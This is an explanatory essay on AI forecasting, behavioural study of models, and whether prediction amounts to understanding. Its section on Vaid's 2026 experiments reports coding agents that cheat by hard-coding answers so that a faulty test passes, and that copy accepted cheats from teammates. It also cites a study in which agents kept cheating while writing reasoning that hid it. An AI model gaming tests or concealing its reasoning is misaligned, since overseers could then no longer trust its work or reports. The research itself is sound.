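A language model's loss is an unreliable guide to what the model can do, which is what its users care about. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see whether scores improved smoothly as the loss fell. Scores did so on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, they got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed too much noise or no trend.

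Small changes to an experiment could also change the trend. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores went up and down in one study but improved steadily in another. The two studies trained on some of the same data but differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Changing the text used to measure loss could even reverse which of two training collections looked better. Some irregularities are less serious than they appear. In one of the studies, one test seemed to have no trend only because the models had such similar losses. All of the data came from two earlier projects, so 39% is not an estimate for tasks in general.

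A model that improves steadily can appear to fail for a long time and then suddenly succeed if a task requires it to get many tokens right in a row. Suppose solving a problem takes 20 correct tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of success is p²⁰, which is about 1% when p is 0.8, 12% when p is 0.9 and 82% when p is 0.99.

One response is to forecast in two steps. Marin first uses compute to forecast a smoother quantity, such as the probability a model gives to the correct answer, and then converts this into a test score using a curve fitted to other models. In the Delphi series, these probabilities improved even in smaller models whose scores on some tests stayed near chance. However, *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that one version of the second step requires reference models that already score higher than the model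 being forecast, and a company training the world's most capable model has none. The smoother quantity also followed a much less regular trend in models that were trained further after the initial run.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to forecast scores from the losses on individual tokens, instead of looking for a simple formula for every task. The 2026 paper by Lourie and colleagues relies on the fact that models trained on the same data tend to have the same abilities if they have the same loss, even when their designs differ. An engineer can use this to compare two designs by their loss, but not to forecast what abilities will appear at a loss no model has yet reached.

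### Trends over time

Some forecasts extend a line through the scores of past models using only the date as input, not the models' size or training data. An engineer can use a scaling law to estimate what would happen with twice as many tokens, but can't use a date-based forecast this way because the date isn't something an engineer can change.

One such trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to how long the tasks take people. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) cut its estimate of the horizon's doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, which raised the estimated growth from about 4.6-fold a year to 6.9-fold. The estimate changed largely because the measurements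 had changed. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a time horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. By the end of 2026, the horizon would reach about 20 hours if it doubles every 196 days and 41 hours if it doubles every 131. The essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast for the same date with a median of 24 hours and a 60% chance of falling between about 15 and 40. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 with a horizon of about 12 hours, while even the faster trend would have predicted just over 7.

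These numbers are very uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 2.7 to 10.4 hours, which is nearly two doublings. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR needed longer ones. A forecast of 24 hours is hard to check if there are few tasks of that length. When Metavert read METR's data in October 2026, the last logged update was from May, too early to include the models released that autumn.

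The Epoch Capabilities Index has kept up better. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one scale to compare new models with older ones evaluated on easier tests. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174.

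Using Epoch's current scores, we can work out what a forecaster would have expected for that month:

| Starting point | Points per year | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (September 2024), at the pace of non-reasoning models | 6 | 150 |
| o1-mini, at the later trend | 14 | 167 |
| o3 (April 2025), at the later trend | 14 | 169 |
| o3, on a line through o1-mini and o3 | 17.6 | 175 |

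Fable 5.2 was five to seven points above the 14-point trend, or roughly four to six months ahead of it. The line through two models came closest, but probably by luck, since the 14-point trend rests on many more. The first row shows a more serious risk. Someone who extended the slower trend in 2024 would have missed by 24 points, because developers had found a new way to train models, which the earlier scores could not have revealed. The scores also cannot show whether Fable 5.2 marks another such change.

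Combining results into a single number can also obscure differences between models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, but scored three points lower than Fable 5.1 on software (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Even a correct forecast of the index may be of little help in predicting how well models do work outside the tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

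## What can be learned by studying AI systems through their behavior?

Researchers can learn what an AI system does in particular circumstances, and which changes in those circumstances alter its behavior, without knowing how it works inside. In *Machine behaviour*, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) proposed a science of this kind, modeled on the study of animals and people. Quanta Magazine (2019) reports that Rahwan's 22 co-authors came from fields ranging from robotics to anthropology.

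Rahwan and colleagues proposed studying AI systems through their behavior partly because companies keep the code and training data of many widely used systems secret, so outsiders can observe only inputs and outputs. Even people who have the code often cannot predict from it what a system will do. Rahwan and colleagues also pointed out that most of the people who study AI systems are the people who build them. Builders usually check whether a system does its intended job, and few have training in behavioral experiments. A test of accuracy will not reveal whether rival shops' pricing algorithms collude, or how a self-driving car divides risk between its passengers and pedestrians.

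### Four questions about one habit

Rahwan and colleagues borrowed their framework from Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behavior. Tinbergen asked about a behavior's mechanism, development, function and evolution. We can ask the same about Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to answer math problems with Python code that it cannot run.

| Question | A bird's song | Qwen's Python code |
|---|---|---|
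| Mechanism | What triggers the song, and which nerves and muscles produce it? | Which prompts trigger code, and which parts of the network produce it? |
| Development | Did the bird learn the song from its parents? | Which training data and rewards produced the habit? |
| Function | Does the song attract mates? | Does the habit raise test scores, so that more people use the model? |
| Evolution | Did the bird's ancestors sing something similar? | Did earlier Qwen models write code, and did developers pass the habit on by reusing data or weights? |

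Researchers found, without looking inside the network, that training with random rewards strengthened the habit. This answered part of the development question.

Function can also mean the job that training prepares a model to do. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that people write the training objective, so it is one of the few things about a model that they understand well, and they can use it to reason about how the model might behave. A model trained to predict the next word learns which words are likely, so it might favor a likely answer even when a problem has only one correct answer. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, cite research that found language models do reason this way.

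### Vignettes, test batteries, interventions and field observation

A vignette is a short made-up situation in which researchers can vary one detail at a time. Economists use simple games in a similar way. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026) describes how researchers can work out, from a model's choices, what objective it acts as if it were pursuing. Suppose a model can give up $1 so that a partner receives $k, and suppose it acts as if it gave the partner's money a weight of w and its own a weight of 1 − w. It should then give up the dollar whenever

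wk > 1 − w

If the model gives up the dollar when k is 3 but not when k is 1, w must lie between 1/4 and 1/2. It should then also give up the dollar when k is 4 and keep it when k is 0.5, which researchers can check. The model need not calculate anything like this internally. The estimate holds only for the prompts and situations that produced it, and nobody yet knows whether such objectives carry over to new situations better or worse in AI systems than in people.

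A vignette shows how a model answers a question about a situation, but the model may act differently when it is actually in that situation. For example, a model that condemns cheating when asked may still cheat on a programming task. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) has separate sections on moral judgment and moral behavior.

Psychologists' test batteries test a wider range of behavior. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes CogBench, which puts language models through seven psychology experiments. Its developers tested 35 models and found that larger models and those further trained with reinforcement learning came closer to human performance.

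Tests built for people may lack construct validity when used on a model, meaning they may not measure the property they are supposed to measure. In one well-known test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A young child who expects Sally to look in the basket probably understands that Sally has a false belief. A language model may give the same answer simply because the puzzle and its solution appeared many times in its training text.

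*Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a model may match people's average score while responding to different cues. For example, people might rate the blame for harming someone at 8 if the harm was deliberate and 2 if it was accidental, while a model rates it at 8 if the victim died and 2 if the victim survived. If half the stories involve deliberate harm and half involve a death, both sets of ratings average 5. To discover the difference, researchers would have to vary intention and outcome separately.

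Interventions can show what a system responds to in a realistic setting. Cherep and colleagues built software that changes one thing on a web page, such as a product's price or rating, before the page reaches an AI shopping agent. If the agent's choices change consistently, the edit must be the cause. The researchers found that the agents were far more sensitive than human shoppers to every signal they tested.

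Researchers can also observe systems in ordinary use to learn what happens outside the laboratory, but this is a poor way to separate causes. If two shops' pricing algorithms raise prices on the same day, the algorithms may be colluding or both reacting to higher costs.

### Competing frameworks

Zhang, Feng and colleagues contrast the behavioral approach with a "model-centric" one that explains AI from the inside. They compare a model to a brain, which makes behavior possible but does not determine it, because experience and surroundings matter too. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) discuss groups of agents in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*. They draw on an old debate in psychology over whether personality or situation explains what people do, and argue that researchers must study how the two interact. They also call for more causal inference,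 but acknowledge that causes are hard to trace when every agent influences the others.

Cherep and colleagues' position paper, from August 2026, objects mainly to judging agents by results alone. Two agents may both fix a bug well enough to pass every test, though one repaired the program and the other wrote special code for the cases in the tests. In their notation, M is the score and φ is the property that someone cares about, here the agent's strategy. If agents A and B have

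M(A) = M(B) but φ(A) ≠ φ(B)

then the score does not identify the strategy. A behavioral test adds another measurement, such as the size of each edit, that differs whenever the strategies do. This is a demanding standard, since researchers have to know how a strategy will show itself before they can design the test.

An example from robotics shows why measuring more than performance on standard tests can matter. A simple controller that moved a robot's legs in a fixed rhythm, ignoring all sensors, was competitive with trained controllers on those tests. When the sensors became noisy, the trained controllers did much worse and the simple one kept working.

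*AI Behavioral Science*, a draft from November 2026, focuses more on the difficulties of measurement. A model's answers vary randomly, no single wording of a question is the natural one, and the model may change between tests. The draft therefore calls for standards for reporting these conditions.

### How cheating spreads among AI agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) investigated why AI agents copy one another's cheating. The study comprises 17 experiments and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it took part in. Before each experiment, Vaid recorded the design, the planned analysis and the predicted range of the result.

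Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which was wrong. For example, the faulty test might require 13 when the right output was 12, so every correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code for particular test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, such as by adding a line that returned 13 for that one input.

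#### One sentence and one label

Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of everyone's submissions. In the first round, 33% cheated, even though the record was still empty.

The cause was a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. In teams with an empty record and without the sentence, only 4 of 68 did.

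A single sentence can therefore change a model's behavior enormously, which makes it very hard to state how often a model cheats. *AI Behavioral Science* notes that models can even answer paraphrases of the same question differently. But Vaid was comparing agents' behavior with and without the sentence, so the effect of wording was a finding rather than a source of error.

Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Some problems may tempt every agent to cheat, so this difference alone does not prove that they were copying. Vaid therefore planted the same cheat in new records and varied only the information about it. Agents copied the cheat 96% of the time when it was marked as accepted, and 68% of the time when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer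 approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat still cheated.

#### Permission or method

Vaid considers two explanations. Agents may treat acceptance as permission, or the cheat may show them a method they would not have thought of. The sentence about acceptance made agents cheat even when they had no cheat to copy, which supports the first explanation. Two results support the second. Agents copied rejected cheats, and when Vaid showed lone agents a working cheat with no author or label, the number who cheated rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Both explanations are probably partly right.

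Agents often wrote that they had copied a cheat because the record showed it as accepted. These explanations are weaker evidence than the experiments with labels, because other researchers have found that models' written reasoning can leave out what influenced them. In one earlier study that Vaid describes, developers penalized agents for reasoning that revealed cheating. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid it.

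Vaid's experiments also help explain why another team's agents could not stop a cheat from spreading after they reported it to their group. A warning in the team chat cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 when the cheat had no label. In a later experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabeled cheat, compared with 82% after the same warning about an accepted one.

#### How far the results reach

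In larger networks, each of 256 agents saw the work of six neighbours, and Vaid planted one cheater. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

Cheating rates also depend on the model. After seeing one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time instead of 9%, and GPT-5.6 Terra 58% instead of 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A ranking of companies' models can therefore soon be out of date, or be wrong for a different setting. The effect of an accepted cheat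 looks more durable, since it appeared in every OpenAI model Vaid tested and in two open models.

These are causal findings, and nearly all of them came from behavior alone. They answer the kind of question Woodward considers essential to explanation, such as what would happen if someone deleted the sentence about acceptance. But they cover a narrow range of conditions. About 80% of the agents ran on one model, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and some agents may have suspected they were being tested.

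### Predicting success on a single question

A model's average score does little to predict whether it will answer a particular question correctly. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) try to predict this by measuring each question's demands and each model's abilities on the same scales.

"General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power" introduces 18 scoring guides, each defining a scale for how much a question demands of a model. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge, and features such as how unusual a question is. A language model used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 0 to 5 or above on every scale, and people checked a sample of the ratings. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it gets about half the questions right.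 Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are (1, 2, 4, 2) and a question's demands are (0, 4, 1, 0). The model will probably fail because the question demands a 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2.

To make the forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest for each of 15 language models, using the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared this approach with two methods that worked from the question's text, one using lists of numbers that represent its words and the other using a fine-tuned Llama model. Each method's score, called AUROC, is the probability that it gave a higher chance of success to a random question the language model being forecast got right than to a random one it got wrong, so guessing scores 0.5.

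| Questions | Demand ratings | Word representations | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings predicted no better than the fine-tuned Llama. They did better under distribution shift, where the word representations became useless. But forecasts from the ratings also got worse for some of the strongest models. For OpenAI's o1, the score fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Microsoft's summary, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. In the 2025 paper, however, the AUROC for GPT-4o is 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.83 on new benchmarks.

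Researchers can also use the ratings to check construct validity. A civil service examination that was supposed to test logical reasoning also required several other abilities, so a low score does not necessarily mean poor reasoning. Several tests of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty, so they could not show how difficult a question had to be before a model failed.

Zhou and colleagues compared different questions with different demands, so these results don't support their description of their explanations as causal. To show that a particular demand caused a failure, they would have to change that demand and keep the rest of the question the same, as Vaid did with the labels.

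Their approach remains fairly useful even though models are replaced quickly. By the time the study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 (Cambridge Judge Business School, *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, 2026), developers had moved on from many of the 15 models. Researchers can measure a new model on the same scales because its profile does not depend on how other models did. They will need harder questions, though, since even in 2025 the best models often succeeded at level 5.

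### The fate of behaviorism

Psychologists have already tried to build a science on behavior alone. In the early twentieth century, behaviorists rejected the study of people's reports about their own minds. B. F. Skinner held that psychologists should examine only external stimuli and observable behavior. Cherep and colleagues recount that behaviorists discovered laws of learning, but that in the cognitive revolution of the mid-twentieth century, psychologists returned to studying the mind, using the computer as a model of how it might work.

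Behavioral experiments helped bring about that change. Around 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats wander through a maze for ten days without any food at the end. When the researchers began leaving food there, the rats almost immediately made as few errors as rats that had found food every day. They had evidently learned the layout before being rewarded, which was hard to explain without supposing that they had some internal record of the maze.

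The study of machine behavior differs from behaviorism because it includes mechanism, one of Tinbergen's four questions about behavior. Cherep and colleagues expect behavioral tests to find patterns and interpretability researchers to work out how networks produce them. Mechanisms are easier to study in an open network than in a rat, since researchers can read and change every number inside the network. Outsiders studying a closed commercial model are largely limited to observing its behavior, as Skinner was with his animals, even if they reject behaviorism.

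Vaid used a probe, a formula that detects a particular kind of information in a network's activations, to test whether one open model, Llama-3.1-8B, represented an accepted cheat as permission. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant being told that cheating was allowed, the model scored 0.49 after seeing an accepted cheat (95% interval 0.36 to 0.61) and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without a label (0.22 to 0.47). The intervals overlap considerably, so the evidence for permission from inside the network is much weaker than the evidence from behavior.

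## Does a field that predicts without explaining understand its subject?

Researchers can rarely predict well without understanding something, but how much machine learning researchers understand depends on whether the subject is training, trained networks or the world.

### Babylonians and Ionians

In *Foresight and Understanding* (1961), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin contrasted two ancient approaches to the sky. Babylonian astronomers kept records for centuries and looked for cycles. Lunar eclipses, for example, tend to recur after 223 lunar months, or a little over 18 years. MIT Physics' *Big Data Doesn’t Interpret Itself* recounts that the Babylonians forecast eclipses simply by assuming such cycles would continue. In Toulmin's view, they could not explain why their forecasts worked.

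The Greek thinkers of Ionia, on the coast of modern Turkey, had explanations but few forecasts. Anaximander held that the sun was a wheel full of fire with one opening, and that an eclipse happened when something blocked it. Nobody could use this idea to predict when the next eclipse would happen. Science 2.0's *Why Greeks Were Theorists* summarizes another book, by Toulmin and June Goodfield, which argues that the Greeks were relatively bad at astronomical prediction for a long time.

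Historians disagree about whether the Babylonians' numerical schemes count as theories. Rochberg (2024), in *Astronomy, Ṭupšarrūtu, and Knowledge in the Cuneiform World*, criticizes histories that treat Greek science as the model for all science. Toulmin's contrast may therefore be unfair to the Babylonians, but it still shows that a field can have forecasts without explanations, or the reverse.

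Machine learning mostly resembles Babylonian astronomy, since engineers extend scaling curves much as the Babylonians extended cycles. But the field also has Ionian explanations, such as the one about shifting layer inputs that accompanied batch normalization. Its great advantage over both the Babylonians and the Ionians is that researchers can experiment. An engineer can shorten the warmup and train the network again to see what happens, which the Babylonians could not do with the moon and eclipses.

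### Chomsky's bees

At an MIT symposium in 2011, the linguist Noam Chomsky complained, in answer to a question from the psychologist Steven Pinker, that some researchers were content with prediction alone (transcript in Language Log's *Keynote Panel*). He accepted some uses of statistics. In 1955 he had assumed that one could find word boundaries in continuous speech by noticing where the next sound becomes hard to predict. Charles Yang later showed that in English this method finds syllables instead. It works much better when combined with a fact about language, that each word has one peak of stress.

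Chomsky criticized statistical work that ignores the structure of language and counts "approximating unanalyzed data" as success. Someone who filmed enough swarming bees, he said, could predict the next swarm better than bee scientists can. Bee scientists wouldn't care, because they have a different aim. They run experiments, such as having bees fly to an island to see whether they leave an odor trail. Similarly, he said, a statistical analysis of endless video from his office window would predict how the leaves outside will move far better than any physicist could. In a University of Rochester interview, he added that Galileo and Newton could never have found their laws by collecting such videos. They studied idealized cases, such as balls rolling down frictionless planes.

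Chomsky called treating prediction without explanation as success "novel in the history of science", which is hard to reconcile with Babylonian astronomers' prediction of eclipses without a physical theory. His examples, in which analyzing videos predicts what bees or the wind will do, show that a good forecaster may have no interest in principles, but not that a good forecasting program contains none. He assumes, without showing, that the analysis would reveal nothing about bees or wind.

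### Norvig's reply

In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, Peter Norvig agreed that engineering success is not the only goal of science, but he considered it evidence, though not proof, that a model gets something right. He also denied that accurate description is a new goal. He looked through the then-current issues of *Science* and *Cell* and the 2010 Nobel Prizes in science, and judged that every item was more about accurate modeling than about insight. He admitted that he might be biased and said that all of the items also contained some theoretical insight.

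Norvig's examples from language are more convincing. English speakers learn the spelling rule "I before E except after C". Using a trillion words of text, Norvig calculated that "I before E" alone is right 79.3% of the time, and that adding the exception lowers this to 75.3%, because words that break it, like "science" and "ancient", are so common. A simple principle can feel like insight and still be wrong. Norvig conceded that a table of every four-letter sequence would be far more accurate but would give no concise insight into spelling. Such insight would require knowledge of sounds, syllables and the languages that words come from.

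Chomsky argued in 1957 that "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse are not, although English speakers had never encountered either sequence. He used the example against statistical models. Norvig later trained a crude statistical model on books published from 1800 to 1954, and it assigned the grammatical version a probability about 10,000 times higher, which suggests that word counts had captured something about grammar.

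Norvig is less persuasive when he assigns "why" questions to religion and philosophy. He compares Chomsky to a television host who claimed that nobody can explain the tides, yet he also writes that gravity explains them concisely. Chomsky wants the same kind of ordinary scientific explanation for language.

### The complete lookup table

One of Norvig's examples is also useful to his opponents. When the justices of the US Supreme Court meet, each shakes hands with every other. If n justices attend, the number of handshakes is

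h = n(n − 1) / 2

because each of the n justices shakes n − 1 hands, and this counts every handshake twice. Someone could use a table instead:

| Justices | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handshakes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 21 | 28 | 36 |

The table is always right for a court of nine, but someone who had only the table would not know why six justices make 15 handshakes. The lookup-table argument extends this to any subject. Someone with a table of every possible situation and what happens next could predict everything without being able to explain anything, so even perfect prediction is not understanding.

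Norvig points out that the formula and the table describe the same function for up to nine justices. If Congress added a tenth, the formula would give 45, but the table would have no entry. Part of the argument's appeal may therefore come from our suspicion that any real table will lack entries for some cases.

Laplace's demon is an imaginary being that can predict everything because it has complete information about a world without chance. In 1978 Salmon argued that we would still want explanations even if we had the demon's powers. But in 1989 he wrote that the demon "would have no occasion to ask 'Why?'"

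Heather Douglas (2009), in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, argues that people need explanations because the world is too complicated to handle fact by fact. An explanation makes it manageable enough for people to work out new predictions, which then test the explanation. Uranus and Mercury, for example, both strayed from the paths that Newton's theory predicted. An unknown planet, Neptune, caused Uranus's deviation, but Mercury's was due to a fault in the theory itself. Douglas requires only that an explanation lead to further predictions that people can test, whereas Hempel and Oppenheim required it to be able to predict the event it explains.

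By this standard, Anaximander's wheel and Kipling's story of how the leopard got its spots are both scientifically suspect. Douglas also cites the philosopher J. D. Trout, who argued that the feeling of understanding can come from overconfidence and hindsight. Checking forecasts at least protects a field from mistaking that feeling for knowledge. But her argument only partly supports a field that predicts without explaining, because she thinks scientists find new things to test through explanations.

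The complete table would be too large to build. Norvig calculates that with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, a table for predicting each word from the previous two needs 10¹⁵ probabilities. Using the previous ten words would require 10⁵⁵, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. A language model must therefore predict text without storing a probability for every sequence.

### Understanding as compression

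Daniel Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* (2019) proposes that understanding consists of compression. On his account, one person understands something better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate representation. As a graduate student, Wilkenfeld knew someone who had memorized an entire logic proof for an exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten one step. A trained logician remembers a few rules and the general plan, and can rebuild the rest.

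Statisticians have a way to measure this. Let L(D) be the length of a set of data D written out in full. A model M compresses the data if

L(M) + L(D | M) < L(D)

where L(M) is the length of the model and L(D | M) is the length of whatever still has to be written down once the model is known.

In the handshake example, each number in the table takes 6 bits, so the ten entries take 60. The formula's eight characters take 8 bits each, or 64 in total, so the formula saves nothing for a court of nine. But a table for every attendance from 0 to 999 would take about 19,000 bits, while the formula would still take 64. (This doesn't count the arithmetic that the formula's user needs to know.) The compression account therefore leads to the same conclusion as the lookup-table argument, that the owner of a large table understands very little. It adds that the owner lacks the pattern that makes most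 of the table unnecessary.

Having a table does not by itself prevent understanding. Wilkenfeld has memorized the multiplication table up to 12, but he also understands multiplication because he can rebuild the table by repeated addition.

The account has some awkward consequences. Wilkenfeld discusses 22 data points scattered around a simple curve, and a much more complicated curve that passes closer to them. He accepts that the complicated curve would give more understanding to someone who cared only about those 22 points, but he prefers the simple one because it is a better guide to new data. So compressing past observations is not enough for understanding, and much depends on which future cases count.

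Data can be compressed by finding the wrong pattern. In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) imagine a stenographer who rewrites Tycho Brahe's catalogue of planetary positions in shorthand. Kepler also compressed Brahe's observations, into three laws. Both versions are shorter than the original, but only Kepler's can be used to work out where Venus will be, because the stenographer found regularities in the notation rather than in the planets' motion. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that compression is only the "shadow" of understanding. In their view, understanding a subject means having a mental model of how its parts are connected, and this model makes compression possible because people don't have to store what they can predict.

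Queloz and Beckmann also explain why people value understanding. We need to know who will remain competent in unfamiliar conditions, and evidence of past performance is slow to collect and sometimes misleading. If two students get full marks on an exam but one memorized the answers, a few questions about what would happen if things were different will usually show which one understands the material. Queloz and Beckmann say that such signs of understanding work "at least for human agents", so answering the same questions correctly may be weaker evidence that a machine understands.

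### Understanding in degrees, and of what

On these accounts, whether a whole field understands its subject makes little sense as a yes-or-no question. Wilkenfeld compares people by how much they understand. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, adds that someone can understand some properties of a system but not others.

Researchers understand the training process in outline. The scaling formula that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted to 240 training runs has only five constants, but researchers don't agree on why it has its shape. In that respect it is roughly like Kepler's laws, which described the planets' orbits without explaining them. Researchers can explain some other rules. For example, the rule for lowering the learning rate as a network gets wider follows from a calculation about how updates add up.

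Researchers understand a trained network much less. The only description that reproduces everything SmolLM3 does is its 3 billion weights. Engineers can shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely, but the result is still a list of weights rather than a short general rule like one of Kepler's laws. Researchers do know some simpler facts about particular models, such as Vaid's finding that agents are much more likely to cheat after seeing a cheat that was accepted. These facts cover a tiny part of what the models do.

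Researchers who use a network to study something else may end up understanding neither the network nor their subject. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* warns that AI tools may deliver "answers without insight, prediction without compression" and leave neuroscientists with a model as mysterious as the brain.

The network might still understand the brain in Freeborn's deliberately minimal sense, which requires an internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to its target and supports reliable prediction. He argues that networks often meet these conditions but that their understanding is "fractured", made up of locally reliable pieces instead of a few general principles. The orbit transformer, with its many rules of thumb, seems to be an example.

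### Must a person hold the understanding?

This question has become practical because AI agents now do much of machine learning research. Wilkenfeld treats understanding as something a person has, though he allows that institutions might have it too. He says that someone who only knows which button produces a set of predictions, or only knows whom to ask, does not understand much. On this view, Karpathy gained little understanding of training from his agent's list of improvements.

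Wilkenfeld restricts understanding to persons more as a starting point than as a conclusion. Freeborn drops this restriction, and Queloz and Beckmann define understanding for any "cognitive system". They argue that people favor short principles that fit into a conversation because people have to teach and to show others that they know what they are doing. A system trained only for accuracy has neither need, so Queloz and Beckmann expect it to develop "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated to pass on.

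An AI system could therefore understand something that its field does not. If the system stated a rule that let other researchers, human or artificial, correctly predict the results of experiments nobody had run, the field would gain understanding, regardless of who found the rule. Faster training scripts alone would give the field methods that work without an explanation of why they work.

### What would prove each side wrong?

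Greater accuracy could not change Chomsky's mind, because he already grants that predictions made from the videos would be more accurate than the physicists'. He would have to change his mind if researchers extracted a new principle of language from a statistical model with no built-in linguistic structure, and that principle then held in experiments on speakers.

Norvig treats predictive success as evidence that a model has got something right. He would be wrong if researchers kept finding networks that predicted almost perfectly but had captured nothing of the system that produced the data. The orbit transformer is some evidence against his view, but Liu and colleagues could read the forces almost perfectly from a redesigned version.

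Douglas's view would be hard to defend if researchers without explanations made successful new predictions as easily as researchers with them. Teams of AI agents could test this. One team would get only a table of past training results, the other would get the same table plus the best available explanations, and both would forecast runs far outside the table's range.

The compression account would fail if someone could rebuild every relevant fact from a short, accurate representation yet clearly not understand the subject. The nearest known case comes from logic, where a single symbol, ↑, meaning "not both", can replace "and", "or" and "not". But "A or B" then becomes "(A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B)", and most people find proofs written this way much harder to follow. Queloz and Beckmann reply that the smaller vocabulary is not real compression, because everything written with the symbol gets longer.

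If the field's forecasts failed on a new kind of network and nobody could work out which assumption was wrong, that would be a reason to doubt that the field understands training. There would be reason to think it does more than extend curves if theorists calculated a scaling law's exponents from the properties of a new data set before anyone had trained a network on it.

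## What would show that a trained network has been understood?

Researchers have no agreed test for whether a trained network has been understood. The strongest evidence would be a short explanation that matches the network's internal steps and correctly predicts what happens when someone changes them. Predicting the network's ordinary answers is much weaker evidence, because people can usually do that without knowing the internal steps. Trying each proposed test on a network small enough to explain almost completely is the easiest way to see what the test can establish.

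### A network that adds on a circle

Addition modulo 113 is ordinary addition that starts again from 0 on reaching 113, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorized those pairs, but took about 10,000 passes through them to get nearly all the others right. The researchers then worked out how it got them right.

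The network places each number a on a circle, at the angle wa, where

w = 2πk / 113

and k is a whole number called the frequency. If k is 14, adding 1 to a number moves it 14/113 of the way around the circle. This network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each of them it adds two numbers by adding their angles:

1. The input weights turn a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
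2. The middle of the network combines these to find the position of the sum on the circle:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. The output weights contain cos(wc) and sin(wc) for every possible answer c. Multiplying and adding gives each answer a score:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

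4. The network adds up the scores from the five frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

For the right answer, a + b − c is 0 or 113, so the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, and every cosine is 1. The right answer to 100 + 50 modulo 113 is 37, which scores 5 if all five frequencies count equally, while 38 scores about −2.

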